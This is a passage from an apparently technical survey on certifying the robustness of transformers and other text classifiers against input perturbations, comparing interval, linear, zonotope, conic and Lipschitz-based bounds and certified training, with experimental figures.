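can be positive, where vⱼ now stands for the value in the chosen direction. With a fixed query, each term depends on one token only, so one can maximize the terms separately and add the results. Repeating the test for different λ then finds the worst case to any desired accuracy.

The same method solves word substitution for one head, because one can try each of the query word's substitutes in turn and treat it as fixed. If 20 words have nine options each, there are about 10¹⁹ possible texts, but the method needs only about 1,600 scores. For a single head, then, the boxes that verifiers draw around synonyms turn an easy problem into a hard one. The method does not extend easily to deeper layers, because after the first attention layer the vector at each position depends on the words chosen at many others, and it could have about as many possible values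 as there are texts.

For heads with a varying query, Ataei proposes a bound based on conic programming, a form of convex optimization. The program has variables for the products of attention weights and token changes, so the bound accounts for which weights can occur with which values. It bounds the exponential from below by the function itself and from above by a straight chord. The program is a relaxation, and its error shrinks with the square of the perturbation radius. Halving the radius roughly halves the output's range and divides the error by about four, so the bound becomes nearly exact for small changes. Bounds that use only intervals have an error proportional to the radius, so the error remains a fixed share of the output's range however small the changes are.

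### A sum of maxima instead of a joint maximum

Most verifiers bound one operation at a time and then combine the results, which can make the final bound too loose. For example, x² + y² has a maximum of 1 on a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin. A method that bounds each square separately gets 1 for each and 2 for the sum, although x² and y² cannot both be 1 on the disc. For a sum of n squares on an n-dimensional ball, the bound is n times too large.

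The variance in layer normalization works in much the same way. Almost all of the change to a vector could occur in any one centred entry, but not in all of them at once. In GPT-2 small, a method that treats the entries separately overestimates the part of the variance that a linear approximation misses by a factor of 767.

Linear bounds have this problem even with the best choice of slopes. A straight line that stays above x² from −1 to 1 must be at least 1 at both ends, so it is also at least 1 in the middle, where x² is 0. The unaltered input lies in the middle of every operation's interval, so the excess heights all occur at the same point and add up, whatever the slopes are. Ataei proves this for one layer of operations and extends it to several layers for small perturbations, under a condition on the slopes. The result applies only to the nonlinear part of a computation, since linear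 bounds reproduce the linear part exactly.

### Tests on GPT-2 small

Ataei tested the theory on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using five prompts of 19 to 22 tokens. The normalized vector of each token a head read could vary within a ball around its original value, with a radius proportional to the vector's length. In one version, the query's token stayed fixed, so Ataei could compare the theory with the exact worst case. In the other, the query's token varied too, and Ataei compared the theory with the worst case a search could find.

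The table gives each bound's median error as a percentage of the range over which the head's output could vary, for queries at the fifth token.

| Query | Radius, share of vector length | IBP | CROWN | Conic bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 570% | 2.0% | 0.39% |
| Fixed | 2% | 1,680% | 25.5% | 4.8% |
| Varying | 0.1% | 720% | 8.3% | 0.93% |
| Varying | 1% | 1,920% | 217% | 9.8% |

IBP's bounds were useless even for a single head. The conic bound was tighter than CROWN's in all 5,760 comparisons, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. With a fixed query, this factor was between 4 and 5 at every radius. With a varying query, it grew from about 8 to 22 as the radius increased. Letting CROWN optimize its slopes reduced the factor only moderately, for example from 22 to 17.5 at the largest radius with a varying query. On one prompt, running the optimization for 500 steps instead of 20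 changed the factor by less than 0.1 percent, in line with the theory. The conic bound's error fell with the radius at almost exactly the predicted rate.

The conic bound is more precise than CROWN but much slower. With a varying query, it took a median of 22 seconds at the fifth token and more than six minutes at the thirteenth, while CROWN needed 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per case. The conic bound is also accurate only for very small changes. Because GPT-2's scores are so sensitive, it stops being accurate at about 0.4 percent of a vector's length, and replacing a word would probably move the vector much further. At a radius of 1 percent, 94 percent of the cases fell in a range where several words compete for attention. In tests on artificial heads, every method gave loose bounds in that range.

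A second experiment examined how loose bounds become when the operations in a whole block (an attention layer and its feed-forward network) are bounded separately. Ataei perturbed one token at the input of a block, subtracted the block's linear approximation, and measured how far the remainder could move the output of a head in the next block. Across 132 cases from four pairs of neighbouring blocks, the theory predicted that separate bounds would be too large by a median factor of 140 (range 33 to 722).

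At the two smaller radii, CROWN's bounds were 1.3 to 2.3 times looser than predicted, and the predicted and actual rankings of cases by looseness had a correlation of 0.98. Sharing one budget among many operations accounted for a factor of about 11. Another factor of about 14 arose because terms with opposite signs did not cancel and the two quantities in a product rarely reached their extremes together.

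The conic bounds cover single heads, starting from the normalized vectors that each head takes as input, and the second experiment measures how loose CROWN's bounds are on the remainders of single blocks. Neither experiment certifies a prediction by GPT-2, and Ataei leaves certification through the full depth of the model to future work.

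## Tighter relaxations and the depth they reach

Conic bounds are accurate but slow, and *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* applies them only to single heads. Certifying whole transformers requires a faster method. Many certificates use linear bound propagation, which bounds each value in the network by linear functions of the input instead of by two fixed numbers. These functions capture how values vary together, so they avoid much of the looseness of interval bound propagation (IBP). They still add some error at almost every nonlinear step, and the papers that followed from 2021 to 2026 mostly try to reduce that error.

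### Lines around a ReLU

Affine layers are already linear, so only the nonlinear steps need approximating. Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. CROWN uses the two lines

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. A common rule sets α to 0 if the interval reaches further below zero than above it, and to 1 otherwise, because this gives the smaller area between the lines. If the interval does not contain zero, the ReLU is linear there and causes no error.

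To bound the margin, the program starts at the last layer and works backwards, replacing each neuron's value by one of its lines until only input variables remain. For a lower bound, it uses the lower line wherever a value has a positive coefficient and the upper line wherever the coefficient is negative. The result is a linear function a·x + b. If the input can move a distance ε from x₀, the smallest value of this function is

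a·x₀ + b − ε‖a‖,

where ‖a‖ is the length of the vector a. The method takes limits only here, at the input, whereas IBP takes them after every layer.

In a purely linear network, this substitution multiplies the weight matrices together, which preserves every cancellation. For the twelve-layer example in which IBP bounded the margin between −3,996 and 4,196, substitution gives the exact range, 36 to 164.

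ReLUs bring back some of the looseness. Take the margin

3.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1. The two ReLUs never add up to more than 2, so the margin is always at least 1.5. IBP allows each of them to reach 2, which gives a lower bound of −0.5, and the proof fails. Each ReLU's input ranges from −2 to 2, so the upper lines are (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. When the program adds them, x₂ cancels and leaves x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. The lower bound on the margin is then 0.5 and the proof succeeds, although the bound is still 1 below the true minimum.

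The missing 1 comes from the gap between the upper line and the ReLU. For an input between −r and r, this gap is widest at zero, where it equals r/2. A gap in one layer widens the intervals in the next, and wider intervals produce larger gaps. So linear bounds also get looser with depth, but only through the nonlinear steps.

### Planes around a product

Attention multiplies pairs of values that both depend on the input, so it needs planes instead of lines. If x lies between l₁ and u₁ and y between l₂ and u₂, then x − l₁ and y − l₂ are never negative, and neither is their product. Multiplying out gives a lower bound that is linear in x and y:

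xy ≥ l₂x + l₁y − l₁l₂.

The same argument with x − l₁ and u₂ − y gives the upper bound

xy ≤ u₂x + l₁y − l₁u₂.

Shi and colleagues used these planes in the first verifier for transformers. The error of the lower plane is exactly (x − l₁)(y − l₂), which is zero along two edges of the box and reaches the product of the two interval widths at the corner where x and y are both largest. Doubling both widths quadruples this maximum error, so products loosen the bounds especially in later layers, where intervals tend to be wider.

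A fixed plane can even give a looser bound than an interval. When x lies between −1 and 1 and is multiplied by itself, the true minimum is 0 and the interval's corner rule gives −1. The fixed lower plane becomes −2x − 1, which falls to −3 at x = 1.

The softmax needs several such steps. Shi and colleagues bound each exponential between two lines, add the bounds, bound the reciprocal of the sum, and use the planes to bound its product with each exponential. They then use another set of planes to bound the product of the attention weights and the values. Each step works with intervals that earlier steps have already widened.

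### Measurements on one to three layers

Shi and colleagues tested these bounds on the one- to three-layer Yelp models described earlier and on similar models for SST, a collection of sentences from film reviews. They trained every model from scratch, with a width of 256 and without the division in the normalization. One word's vector could move in any direction. The figures are averages over every position in ten correctly classified test sentences of at most 32 words. They also searched the vocabulary for the nearest word that flipped the prediction, and the table compares its distance with the certified radii.

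| Dataset | Layers | IBP radius | Linear radius | Nearest flipping word | Linear radius as share of that distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% |
| Yelp | 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 | 14% |
| Yelp | 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 | 7% |
| SST | 1 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.454 | 0.658 | 69% |
| SST | 2 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.315 | 0.628 | 50% |
| SST | 3 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.173 | 0.590 | 29% |

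IBP's certified radii are far too small. On Yelp, the radius certified by linear bounds was about 1,600 times IBP's with one layer, 680,000 times with two and 100 million times with three. Both methods are sound, so the models are robust at any radius that linear bounds certify, and the difference comes from IBP's loose bounds rather than from fragile models.

It is harder to establish whether the linear bounds become looser. The distance to the nearest word that flips the prediction stayed close to 1 on Yelp and fell by only a tenth on SST, and clean accuracy did not fall. It therefore seems unlikely that the three-layer Yelp model is seven times as fragile as the one-layer model. But the search covered only real words. A point between words might flip the prediction at a much shorter distance, and such points could become more common as layers are added. Such fragility may explain part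 of the drop from 48 to 7 percent, though looser bounds are more likely to be the main cause.

These figures cannot simply be extrapolated to twelve layers, because the linear radius did not shrink at a constant rate on either dataset, and each depth is represented by one small model per dataset. On Yelp, adding a second layer shrank the radius by a factor of 3.2 and adding a third shrank it by a factor of 2.1, while on SST the factors were 1.4 and 1.8. The shares also depend on how distance is measured. When every coordinate of the word's vector could change independently by up to ε, the share on Yelp fell from 27 to 3 percent.

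### Zonotopes

A zonotope describes each value as a centre plus multiples of shared error terms, each between −1 and 1. If x = 1 + 2e₁ + e₂ and y = 3 − 2e₁, then x + y = 4 + e₂, because e₁ cancels. Zonotopes represent the output of affine layers exactly, which is one reason *Cert-RNN*, a verifier for recurrent networks, uses them. At a nonlinear step, the verifier bounds each neuron's function between two parallel lines and adds a new error term to cover the gap between them.

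The lines have to be parallel, so a zonotope can be looser than linear bounds at a single step. In the ReLU example above, the zonotope gives the same upper limit of 3 for the sum of the two ReLUs, but a lower limit of −1 instead of 0.

Its advantage appears in later layers, where the new error terms can cancel too. Shi and colleagues' method loses this cancellation at attention layers. Substituting backwards through attention takes a lot of computation, so the method works forwards there and stores only two linear functions of the input to bound each value. Like interval widths under IBP, the gaps between these functions can add up but never cancel.

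*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepT, which extends zonotopes to ball-shaped perturbation sets. The paper reports certified radii 28 times larger on average than the best earlier method's. It also certifies classifiers on long sequences in which any word could be swapped for any of its synonyms. Checking every combination for these texts would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

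*Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), however, describes DeepT as faster than backward substitution but no more precise. The two papers may be referring to different versions of backward substitution, since substituting backwards through every layer also lets errors cancel.

### The softmax in one step

*GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) bounds softmax in a single step instead of a series of steps. Because a word's attention weight rises with its own score and falls with every other score, the slope for each score can be chosen separately. A text of n words therefore requires 2n cases, while extending the usual method for one-variable functions would require up to 3ⁿ. The resulting bounds are linear in all the scores at once and avoid the error that builds up when the exponential and the reciprocal are bounded separately.

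The gain in certified radius over Shi and colleagues' bounds was small in shallow models and usually larger in deeper ones. On SST, it was 3 to 7 percent with three layers and 17 to 34 percent with six. On Yelp, it was 13 to 32 percent with three layers and 45 to 122 percent with six. The running times were similar.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) tightens the bounds further, but only for the softmax. It adds the sorting method described earlier, which finds the exact worst case over separate score intervals, to a verifier like CROWN. The method was tested on image classifiers with one attention layer, which read an image as a row of patches. In telling handwritten zeros from ones, with 16 patches and pixel changes of up to 0.03, it certified 77.8 percent of correctly classified images, compared with 20.3 percent for CROWN. On some small attention blocks, it also certified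 more images than a branch-and-bound search, in less than a tenth of a second instead of several minutes.

The benefit was smaller in a complete block with a residual connection and a feed-forward network. On Fashion-MNIST, a ten-class set of clothing images, certified accuracy at pixel changes of 0.02 rose from 5.6 to 14.0 percent, while clean accuracy was 70.8 percent. An exact softmax does not tighten the score intervals it starts from or the bounds on the layers after it. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi did not test deeper transformers.

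### Choosing better planes

Every product xy has a second pair of planes that touches the surface along the other two edges of the box. Using whichever plane is tighter at each point would give a better bound, but the combined surface has a crease. Tracking the creases from many products would take exponential time.

Liu and colleagues noticed that a ReLU can describe the crease. If U₁ and U₂ are the two upper planes, the lower of them is

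U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂).

Replacing this ReLU with its lower line gives (1 − α)U₁ + αU₂, a weighted average of the two planes, which is also a plane. Lower planes can be averaged in the same way. For the product of x with itself, each of the two lower planes falls to −3, but their equal-weight average is constant at −1.

Liu and colleagues adjust the weights to suit the network by gradient descent, starting from arbitrary values and continuing until the lower bound on the margin becomes positive. In one case where fixed planes failed, the proof succeeded after about 800 steps. The certified radii barely changed in models with one layer, but with six layers the best case was 3.6 times the radius from fixed planes. A faster version, which chooses between the two planes by a simple rule, reached 1.8 times at best and was sometimes worse than the fixed planes.

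Huang and colleagues derived the same weighted averages in a different way. They show that a plane's average error over the box is at least the product of the half-widths of the two intervals, and that every weighted average of the two planes attains this minimum. Average error therefore can't determine which one to use. The best choice depends on the error at the input where the network comes closest to a mistake. Nobody knows that input in advance, so the planes have to be adjusted for each proof.

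They also derived quadratic bounds, whose average error is a third smaller. But a verifier cannot easily pass quadratic functions back through many layers, so they used planes tangent to these bounds. Planes tangent at the middle of the box bring the average error back to the full product. The weighted averages worked better in their tests. On three-layer models, the average radius rose from 0.130 to 0.142 on Yelp and from 0.271 to 0.279 on SST. One check at a fixed radius took up to 100 seconds, compared with at most 21 for fixed planes.

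These average gains of 3 to 9 percent are more representative than the factor of 3.6, which is a best case from deeper models. Better slopes cannot recover the precision lost by bounding each operation separately, as *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* proves for the nonlinear part of a computation.

### Twelve layers

The deepest transformers with complete certificates appear to be the twelve-layer models in *GaLileo*. Zhang, Shen and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers with three, six and twelve layers from scratch, again without the division in the normalization. They certified changes to one word at a time in ten sentences of fewer than 32 words. The table gives average radii for models of width 128. Zhang, Shen and colleagues tested zonotopes only on Yelp, where they give no twelve-layer results for linear bounds.

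| Dataset | Method | 3 layers | 6 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Linear, Shi and colleagues | 0.328 | 0.083 | 0.0037 |
| SST | Linear, GaLileo | 0.337 | 0.111 | 0.0047 |
| Yelp | Linear, Shi and colleagues | 0.137 | 0.0056 | – |
| Yelp | Linear, GaLileo | 0.181 | 0.0081 | – |
| Yelp | Zonotopes, DeepT | 0.194 | 0.088 | 0.025 |
| Yelp | Zonotopes with GaLileo's softmax | 0.216 | 0.078 | 0.068 |

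On SST, going from three to twelve layers shrank the radius by a factor of 70 to 90. At twelve layers, GaLileo's radius was about 27 percent larger than the one from Shi and colleagues' bounds. Wider models did not do worse. At a width of 512, GaLileo's radius fell by a factor of 21, from 0.233 to 0.011.

On Yelp, DeepT's zonotope bounds certified a radius 16 times that of Shi and colleagues' linear bounds at six layers. From three to six layers, the linear radius fell by a factor of 24 and the zonotope radius by a factor of only 2.2. The matching widths and depths suggest that both tests used the same networks. If they did, the six-layer networks were robust at an average radius of about 0.088, most of which the linear bounds missed, and most of the steep fall in the linear radius came from loose bounds rather than fragile models.

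The result for zonotopes with GaLileo's softmax is even more encouraging, because the radius hardly changes between six and twelve layers. However, it is based on few sentences, and the same combination did slightly worse than DeepT at six layers. Zhang, Shen and colleagues also did not search for harmful changes, so nobody knows how far any of the twelve-layer radii are below the true values.

Certified radii shrank much faster with depth in vision transformers. For width-64 classifiers of handwritten digits, where the whole image could change, GaLileo's average certified radius was 0.0037 with two layers, 0.00017 with three and 0.000029 with four.

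The twelve-layer text models are as deep as GPT-2 small but have far fewer weights. Their feed-forward networks have 128 hidden neurons, compared with 3,072 in GPT-2 small. If their attention heads have the usual dimensions, even the widest of these models has only about 14 million weights in its layers, compared with 85 million in GPT-2 small.

Certification has made less progress on pretrained models. Liu and colleagues certified TinyBERT, a compact pretrained model with four layers and a width of 312, and their best radius was about 2.7 times the one from fixed planes. Their version had 80.9 percent clean accuracy on SST, slightly less than their small models trained from scratch. In 2020, Shi and colleagues left out BERT, a widely used pretrained model, because they considered it too hard to certify tightly. Huang and colleagues also stopped at three layers in 2026, citing the limits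 of current methods and of their GPUs.

### Time and memory

Linear bounds need an interval for the input of every nonlinear step, and computing each interval requires substituting back to the start of the network. With m steps, these backward passes cover about m²/2 steps in total, so the work grows with the square of the depth. Because attention links every pair of positions, full backward substitution needs a number of matrices proportional to m²n² for a text of n words.

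Shi and colleagues reduced this to m²n by working forwards through attention, provided that only a few words change. On small Yelp models, full backward substitution took 140 seconds and certified an average radius of 0.947. The mixed method took 26 seconds and certified 0.946. Working forwards throughout took 12 seconds but certified only 0.599.

In Zhang, Shen and colleagues' tests on SST with models of width 128, finding the radius for one word took about 6 seconds with three layers, 16 with six and 53 with twelve. The time roughly tripled when the depth doubled. At that rate, a 48-layer model of the same width would need about ten minutes per word, so computing time alone would not rule out verifying it. DeepT's time grew more slowly, from 24 seconds with three layers to about 110 with twelve, although it has to merge error terms to limit their number. Sentence length made no consistent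 difference, but none of the sentences was longer than 32 words.

Adjusting the planes takes much longer. In Liu and colleagues' SST models, certifying one word with fixed planes took 0.06 seconds for one layer and 11 seconds for six. With adjusted planes, it took 6 seconds for one layer and 16 minutes for six. Both times rose about tenfold between three and six layers. If this continued, certifying one word in a twelve-layer model with adjusted planes would take more than two hours.

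Memory is a more serious limit for long texts. For a model of width d, working forwards with t altered tokens in a text of n tokens requires 2ntd² coefficients for a single layer, because each of the layer's nd values has two linear functions of td input numbers. For 100 tokens at GPT-2 small's width of 768, this comes to about half a gigabyte if one token can change and 47 gigabytes if all of them can. For GPT-2's full context of 1,024 tokens, it is almost five terabytes. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) addresses this by spreading verification over several GPUs, using techniques for training large language models.

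## Bounding the sensitivity of a whole network

Linear bounds and zonotopes require a new calculation for every text. Certification takes less computation if we calculate once, for the whole network, the most it can magnify any change to its input. The answer on a text is then safe if the magnified change is too small to overcome the margin.

### From margin to certified radius

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L such that

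‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖

for all inputs x and x′, where the bars stand for the length of a vector. If the input moves by a distance r, the vector of class scores moves by at most Lr. The margin shrinks most when the correct score falls and the rival's score rises by the same amount, Lr/√2 each. Hence

new margin ≥ old margin − √2·L·r,

which stays positive as long as r is below

certified radius = margin / (√2·L),

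where the margin is the one over the closest rival. With a margin of 3 and L = 2, the radius is about 1.06. It applies to the text as a whole, so if ten words can each move by 0.5, the text can move by 0.5 × √10 ≈ 1.6 and the proof fails.

As with interval widths, rescaling does not help, because dividing all scores by 1,000 shrinks L and the margin equally.

### Multiplying the constants of the layers

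Computing L exactly is NP-hard even for networks without attention, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) note in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, so most methods compute an upper bound. The simplest bound is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. The constant of a weight matrix is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and the constant of ReLU is 1.

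This product can succeed where interval bound propagation (IBP) fails. In the twelve-layer linear example, each layer stretches every vector by √2, so the product is 64, which is exactly how much the whole network stretches a vector. The corners of the starting box lie √2 from its centre, so the margin of 100 can fall by at most 64 × √2 ≈ 91. The margin therefore stays positive, and the proof succeeds. For matrices that preserve length, the product is 1 at any depth.

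Trained layers usually stretch some vectors, and then the product grows exponentially with depth. The table assumes a margin of 3.

| Constant per layer | Bound, 12 layers | Radius, 12 layers | Bound, 48 layers | Radius, 48 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.1 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 1.05 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 10.4 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 130 | 0.016 | 283 million | 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ |

Looseness in the bounds for individual layers multiplies too. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, point out that earlier papers used a Lipschitz constant of 1 for the sigmoid, which LSTM gates use, when the correct value is 1/4. For a chain of twelve sigmoids, this correction makes the bound almost 17 million times smaller.

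The product is also loose when one layer stretches a direction that the next layer shrinks. If the first layer doubles one coordinate and halves the other, and the second layer does the reverse, the product is 4 even though the two layers together leave the input unchanged.

Residual connections loosen the bound further. The Lipschitz constant of a sum can be as large as the sum of the constants, so the bound has to use that sum. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) describes a chain of layers that alternately add and subtract a fixed share of their input. If the share is one half, each pair of layers multiplies a change by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and twelve layers shrink it to 18 percent of its original size. The sum rule gives 1.5 for every layer and about 130 for all twelve, which is 729 times the true value.

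### Why attention has no finite constant

Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Kim and colleagues prove this by looking at a word whose vector is zero. All its attention scores are zero, so it attends equally to every word. A slight change in its vector shifts attention towards some words and away from others, and the farther apart those words' vectors are, the more the output moves.

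Suppose that each word vector is a single number, that its query, key and value all equal that number, and that the text consists of 0, R and −R. As the first word starts to move away from 0, its output moves (2R² + 1)/3 times as fast as the word does. This factor is 1 for R = 1, 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100, and it grows without limit as R increases.

Unbounded inputs are less of an obstacle for text because the vocabulary is finite, so word vectors have a maximum size. Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on bounded inputs, though the constant depends on that size. Layer normalization keeps the inputs of every attention layer bounded, but it has a large Lipschitz constant of its own. Implementations add a small number ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, and the normalization can then magnify changes by up to 1/√ε before the learned scale is applied, which is a factor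 of 1,000 for ε = 10⁻⁶.

Kim and colleagues propose a version of attention that scores two words by the squared distance between query and key instead of their dot product, and that computes queries and keys with the same matrix. Its Lipschitz constant is finite over all inputs, but their bound on that constant grows with the number of words n, roughly as √n·log n when one measures the change to the whole text by Euclidean distance.

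### What is exact in one layer

Emadi derives the exact sensitivity of the softmax for one way of measuring changes. If no score changes by more than a small amount δ, the changes in the attention weights, added up without their signs, come to at most θδ, where

θ = 4P(1 − P).

Here P is the total weight of the group of words whose weight is closest to one half. If the words can be split into two groups of equal weight, θ is 1, its maximum. If one word has 90 percent of the weight, θ is 0.36.

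In three training runs of GPT-2-style models with 774 million parameters, Emadi found that θ stayed close to 1 for most words, although one might expect it to fall as attention becomes more concentrated. Over the first 2,000 updates, the average weight on the most attended word rose from 1 to 17 percent. But the weights could still be split almost evenly, so the median θ was at least 0.995 in every sampled layer. For most words, then, a bound that assumes θ = 1 is nearly tight at the softmax. Some words did become much less sensitive. In the middle layer, the 5th percentile of the estimates for θ was between 0.26 and 0.58, depending on the run.

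The bound for a full attention layer is much looser. It sums over the heads and includes a term that grows with the square of the input size. At the dimensions of GPT-2 small, with normalized inputs and no projection matrix that stretches any vector, the formula gives about 2,300 for one layer. Emadi's results do not establish how sensitivity grows with depth. An earlier version of the paper made claims about this, but Emadi withdrew them after a reader found a counterexample and reviewers found an error in the derivation.

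### Language models with an enforced bound

If the constants of ordinary transformers are too large, one can try to keep them small during training. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, did this for models with 2 million and 145 million parameters. They removed layer normalization and divided attention scores by d instead of √d. They also replaced the residual sum x + block(x) with the weighted average

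((N − 1)/N)·x + (1/N)·block(x),

where N is the number of residual connections. If the block has a constant of 1, the average keeps the bound at 1 instead of letting it double.

After every training step, they capped the largest singular value of each weight matrix, either by scaling down the whole matrix or by reducing mainly the singular values that were too large. They used Muon, a training algorithm whose updates have a known maximum size. This let them prove that the cap always holds for one of their methods.

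The smaller model had three layers and learned to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. With a sensitivity bound below 2, it was right 60 percent of the time. Its loss was 1.29, better than the 1.47 of a published six-layer model without the constraint, though that model may not have been carefully tuned.

The larger model had twelve layers and predicted the next token of internet text, a task that proved much harder under a small sensitivity bound.

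| Model | Cap on weight matrices | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| Constrained | 8 | 10^110 | 36.5% |
| Constrained | 16 | 10^264 | 39.5% |
| Ordinary baseline | none | none | 39.4% |

Matching the baseline required four times as much training text and a sensitivity bound of 10^264. Dividing a margin by that bound gives a radius far below 10^−45, roughly the smallest positive number that the common 32-bit floating-point format can represent.

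The bound grows so large because the constant of attention depends on the size of its inputs. Without normalization, Newhouse and colleagues also have to bound that size, which they do by assuming that every layer enlarges its input as much as its weights allow. If the worst-case size grows by a factor of g per layer, the constant of attention can grow by a factor of g² per layer, and the product over N layers contains g^(N(N−1)). The number of digits in the bound therefore grows with the square of the depth, faster than in the table of constants per layer.

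The true sensitivity is probably far lower than the bound. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, no activation exceeded 160 in the model with the bound of 10^264, while activations in the baseline reached 148,480. This suggests that the network operates far from the worst case that the bound assumes, although small activations on ordinary text do not prove low sensitivity. The experiment thus leaves open whether an accurate language model could have a small Lipschitz constant, but the tested ways of enforcing a small bound reduced accuracy on internet text by almost half.

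Depth may not be the only reason the Shakespeare model did so much better, because no experiment varied depth alone. The two models also differ in width, training text and what they predict, since a character model chooses among far fewer options.

Even a bound of 10 is weak, because Newhouse and colleagues measure changes by the root mean square over a vector's entries, and the output has about 50,000 entries, one for each possible token. A single score can therefore change by up to √50,000 ≈ 224 times the root mean square. If two tokens have vectors of normal size at right angles, certifying a swap between them from this bound alone would require a margin of about 4,500. The margin is the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the first choice is than the second, and no realistic prediction has a margin near 4,500.

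Newhouse and colleagues report no certified accuracy for text, but they did attack two small image classifiers that both had a clean accuracy of about 45 percent. One had a bound of 15.2 and the other a bound of 7,618.8. The classifier with the smaller bound kept more of its accuracy as the attacks grew stronger. Training with a bound can therefore make a network more robust in practice even when the bound is too loose to certify that robustness.

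### Growth bounds for text classifiers

A Lipschitz constant treats all inputs and outputs alike. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, use a growth bound matrix (GBM) instead, whose entry M_ij limits how fast output i can change with input j. If each input j changes by δ_j, output i changes by at most

M_i1|δ₁| + M_i2|δ₂| + …

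During training, they add the sum of all entries to the loss, which pushes the network towards lower sensitivity. They also wrongly state that the largest entry is a Lipschitz constant. For the function x₁ + x₂, both entries are 1, but raising both inputs by 1 raises the output by 2. When changes are measured by their largest coordinate, the correct constant is the largest row sum.

*S-GBT*, the 2026 method by Bouri and colleagues, also limits the second derivatives, which describe how quickly the sensitivity changes. Its bound on the output is the GBM bound plus a term that is quadratic in the changes. For the same matrix M, this bound cannot be tighter than the GBM bound, although Bouri and colleagues describe it as tighter. M limits the first derivatives everywhere, so the GBM bound already covers the whole change in the output, and adding the extra term can only loosen the bound.

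Between −1 and 1, the function x² has a slope of at most 2 and a second derivative of 2. If the input moves from 0 to 0.5, the output changes by 0.25. GBM bounds this change by 1, and S-GBT bounds it by 1.25. A second-order bound that used the slope at the starting point, which is 0 here, would give exactly 0.25. Any advantage of S-GBT must therefore come from its effect on training.

Both papers allow up to eight substitutes per word, as Jia and colleagues did, all within a distance of 0.5 in word-vector space. However, neither paper reports how many texts its method can certify against this set. The figures they call certified accuracy, including the gain of up to 23.4 points for S-GBT, are accuracies under attack, not proofs. The attacks also take their substitutes from other word lists.

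The gains may not be real either, because the two methods may have been tested on different kinds of samples. Bouri and colleagues attack 1,000 texts that the model already classifies correctly, so their figures exclude the errors it makes without an attack. Their GBM figures, however, are identical to those of Bouri and Saoud, who describe attacking a random sample of test texts. The table shows results for one attack, a particle swarm search over combinations of swaps. The last column multiplies the reported S-GBT figure by clean accuracy to put both methods on the same basis.

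| Dataset and model | Clean, GBM | Clean, S-GBT | Under attack, GBM | Under attack, S-GBT as reported | Under attack, S-GBT, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | 90.2% | 79.4% | 84.3% | 92.3% | 73.3% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 89.6% | 88.4% | 84.3% | 92.4% | 81.7% |
| Yahoo, convolutional | 72.8% | 63.3% | 67.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% |
| Yahoo, LSTM | 73.0% | 66.4% | 68.6% | 89.8% | 59.6% |

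If both papers describe their samples correctly, GBM does better in all four cases, and the same holds for the other two attacks. Both methods still do far better than ordinary training, which leaves at most 6.5 percent accuracy under the particle swarm search.

Growth bounds also do not yet cover deep networks. For the convolutional network, the bound covers one layer of filters and the pooling after it. For the LSTM, it covers only the last step in each reading direction, so it does not account for how a change to an early word grows as the network reads on. Bouri and Saoud also tested classifiers that take their word vectors from BERT, and report 90.6 percent accuracy under a different attack. But they froze BERT's twelve layers and bounded only the small classifier on top, so the bound does not limit how much those layers magnify a word swap.

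## Training networks so that their bounds stay tight

Capping a network's weights limits how much it can magnify a change in its input, but the computed bound on its sensitivity can still be far above the true value. To narrow this gap, certified training computes a bound for every training example and adjusts the weights to improve it, which makes the network both more robust and easier to certify. This training can make interval bounds nearly exact, but it restricts what the network can compute, and deeper networks are restricted more.

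### The certified loss

Most classifiers learn by minimizing the cross-entropy loss. If m₁, m₂ and so on are the margins over the rival classes, the loss on one example is

loss = ln(1 + exp(−m₁) + exp(−m₂) + …),

which is close to zero when every margin is large. Ordinary training uses the margins on the unaltered input. Certified training uses lower bounds on the margins over the whole perturbation set, usually from interval bound propagation (IBP). This gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, the highest loss that any input in the set could cause.

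Suppose a two-class model has a margin of 2 on the unaltered input and a minimum margin of 0.8 over the whole set, while IBP's lower bound is −0.5. The ordinary loss is then 0.13, the worst-case loss 0.37 and the certified loss 0.97. Training can reduce the certified loss by making the network more robust, which raises the minimum margin, or by tightening the bound, which moves it closer to that minimum. Adversarial training, the main alternative, searches the set for a harmful input and trains on that. Its loss doesn't depend on the bound and can't exceed 0.37 here, so it does nothing to tighten the bound.

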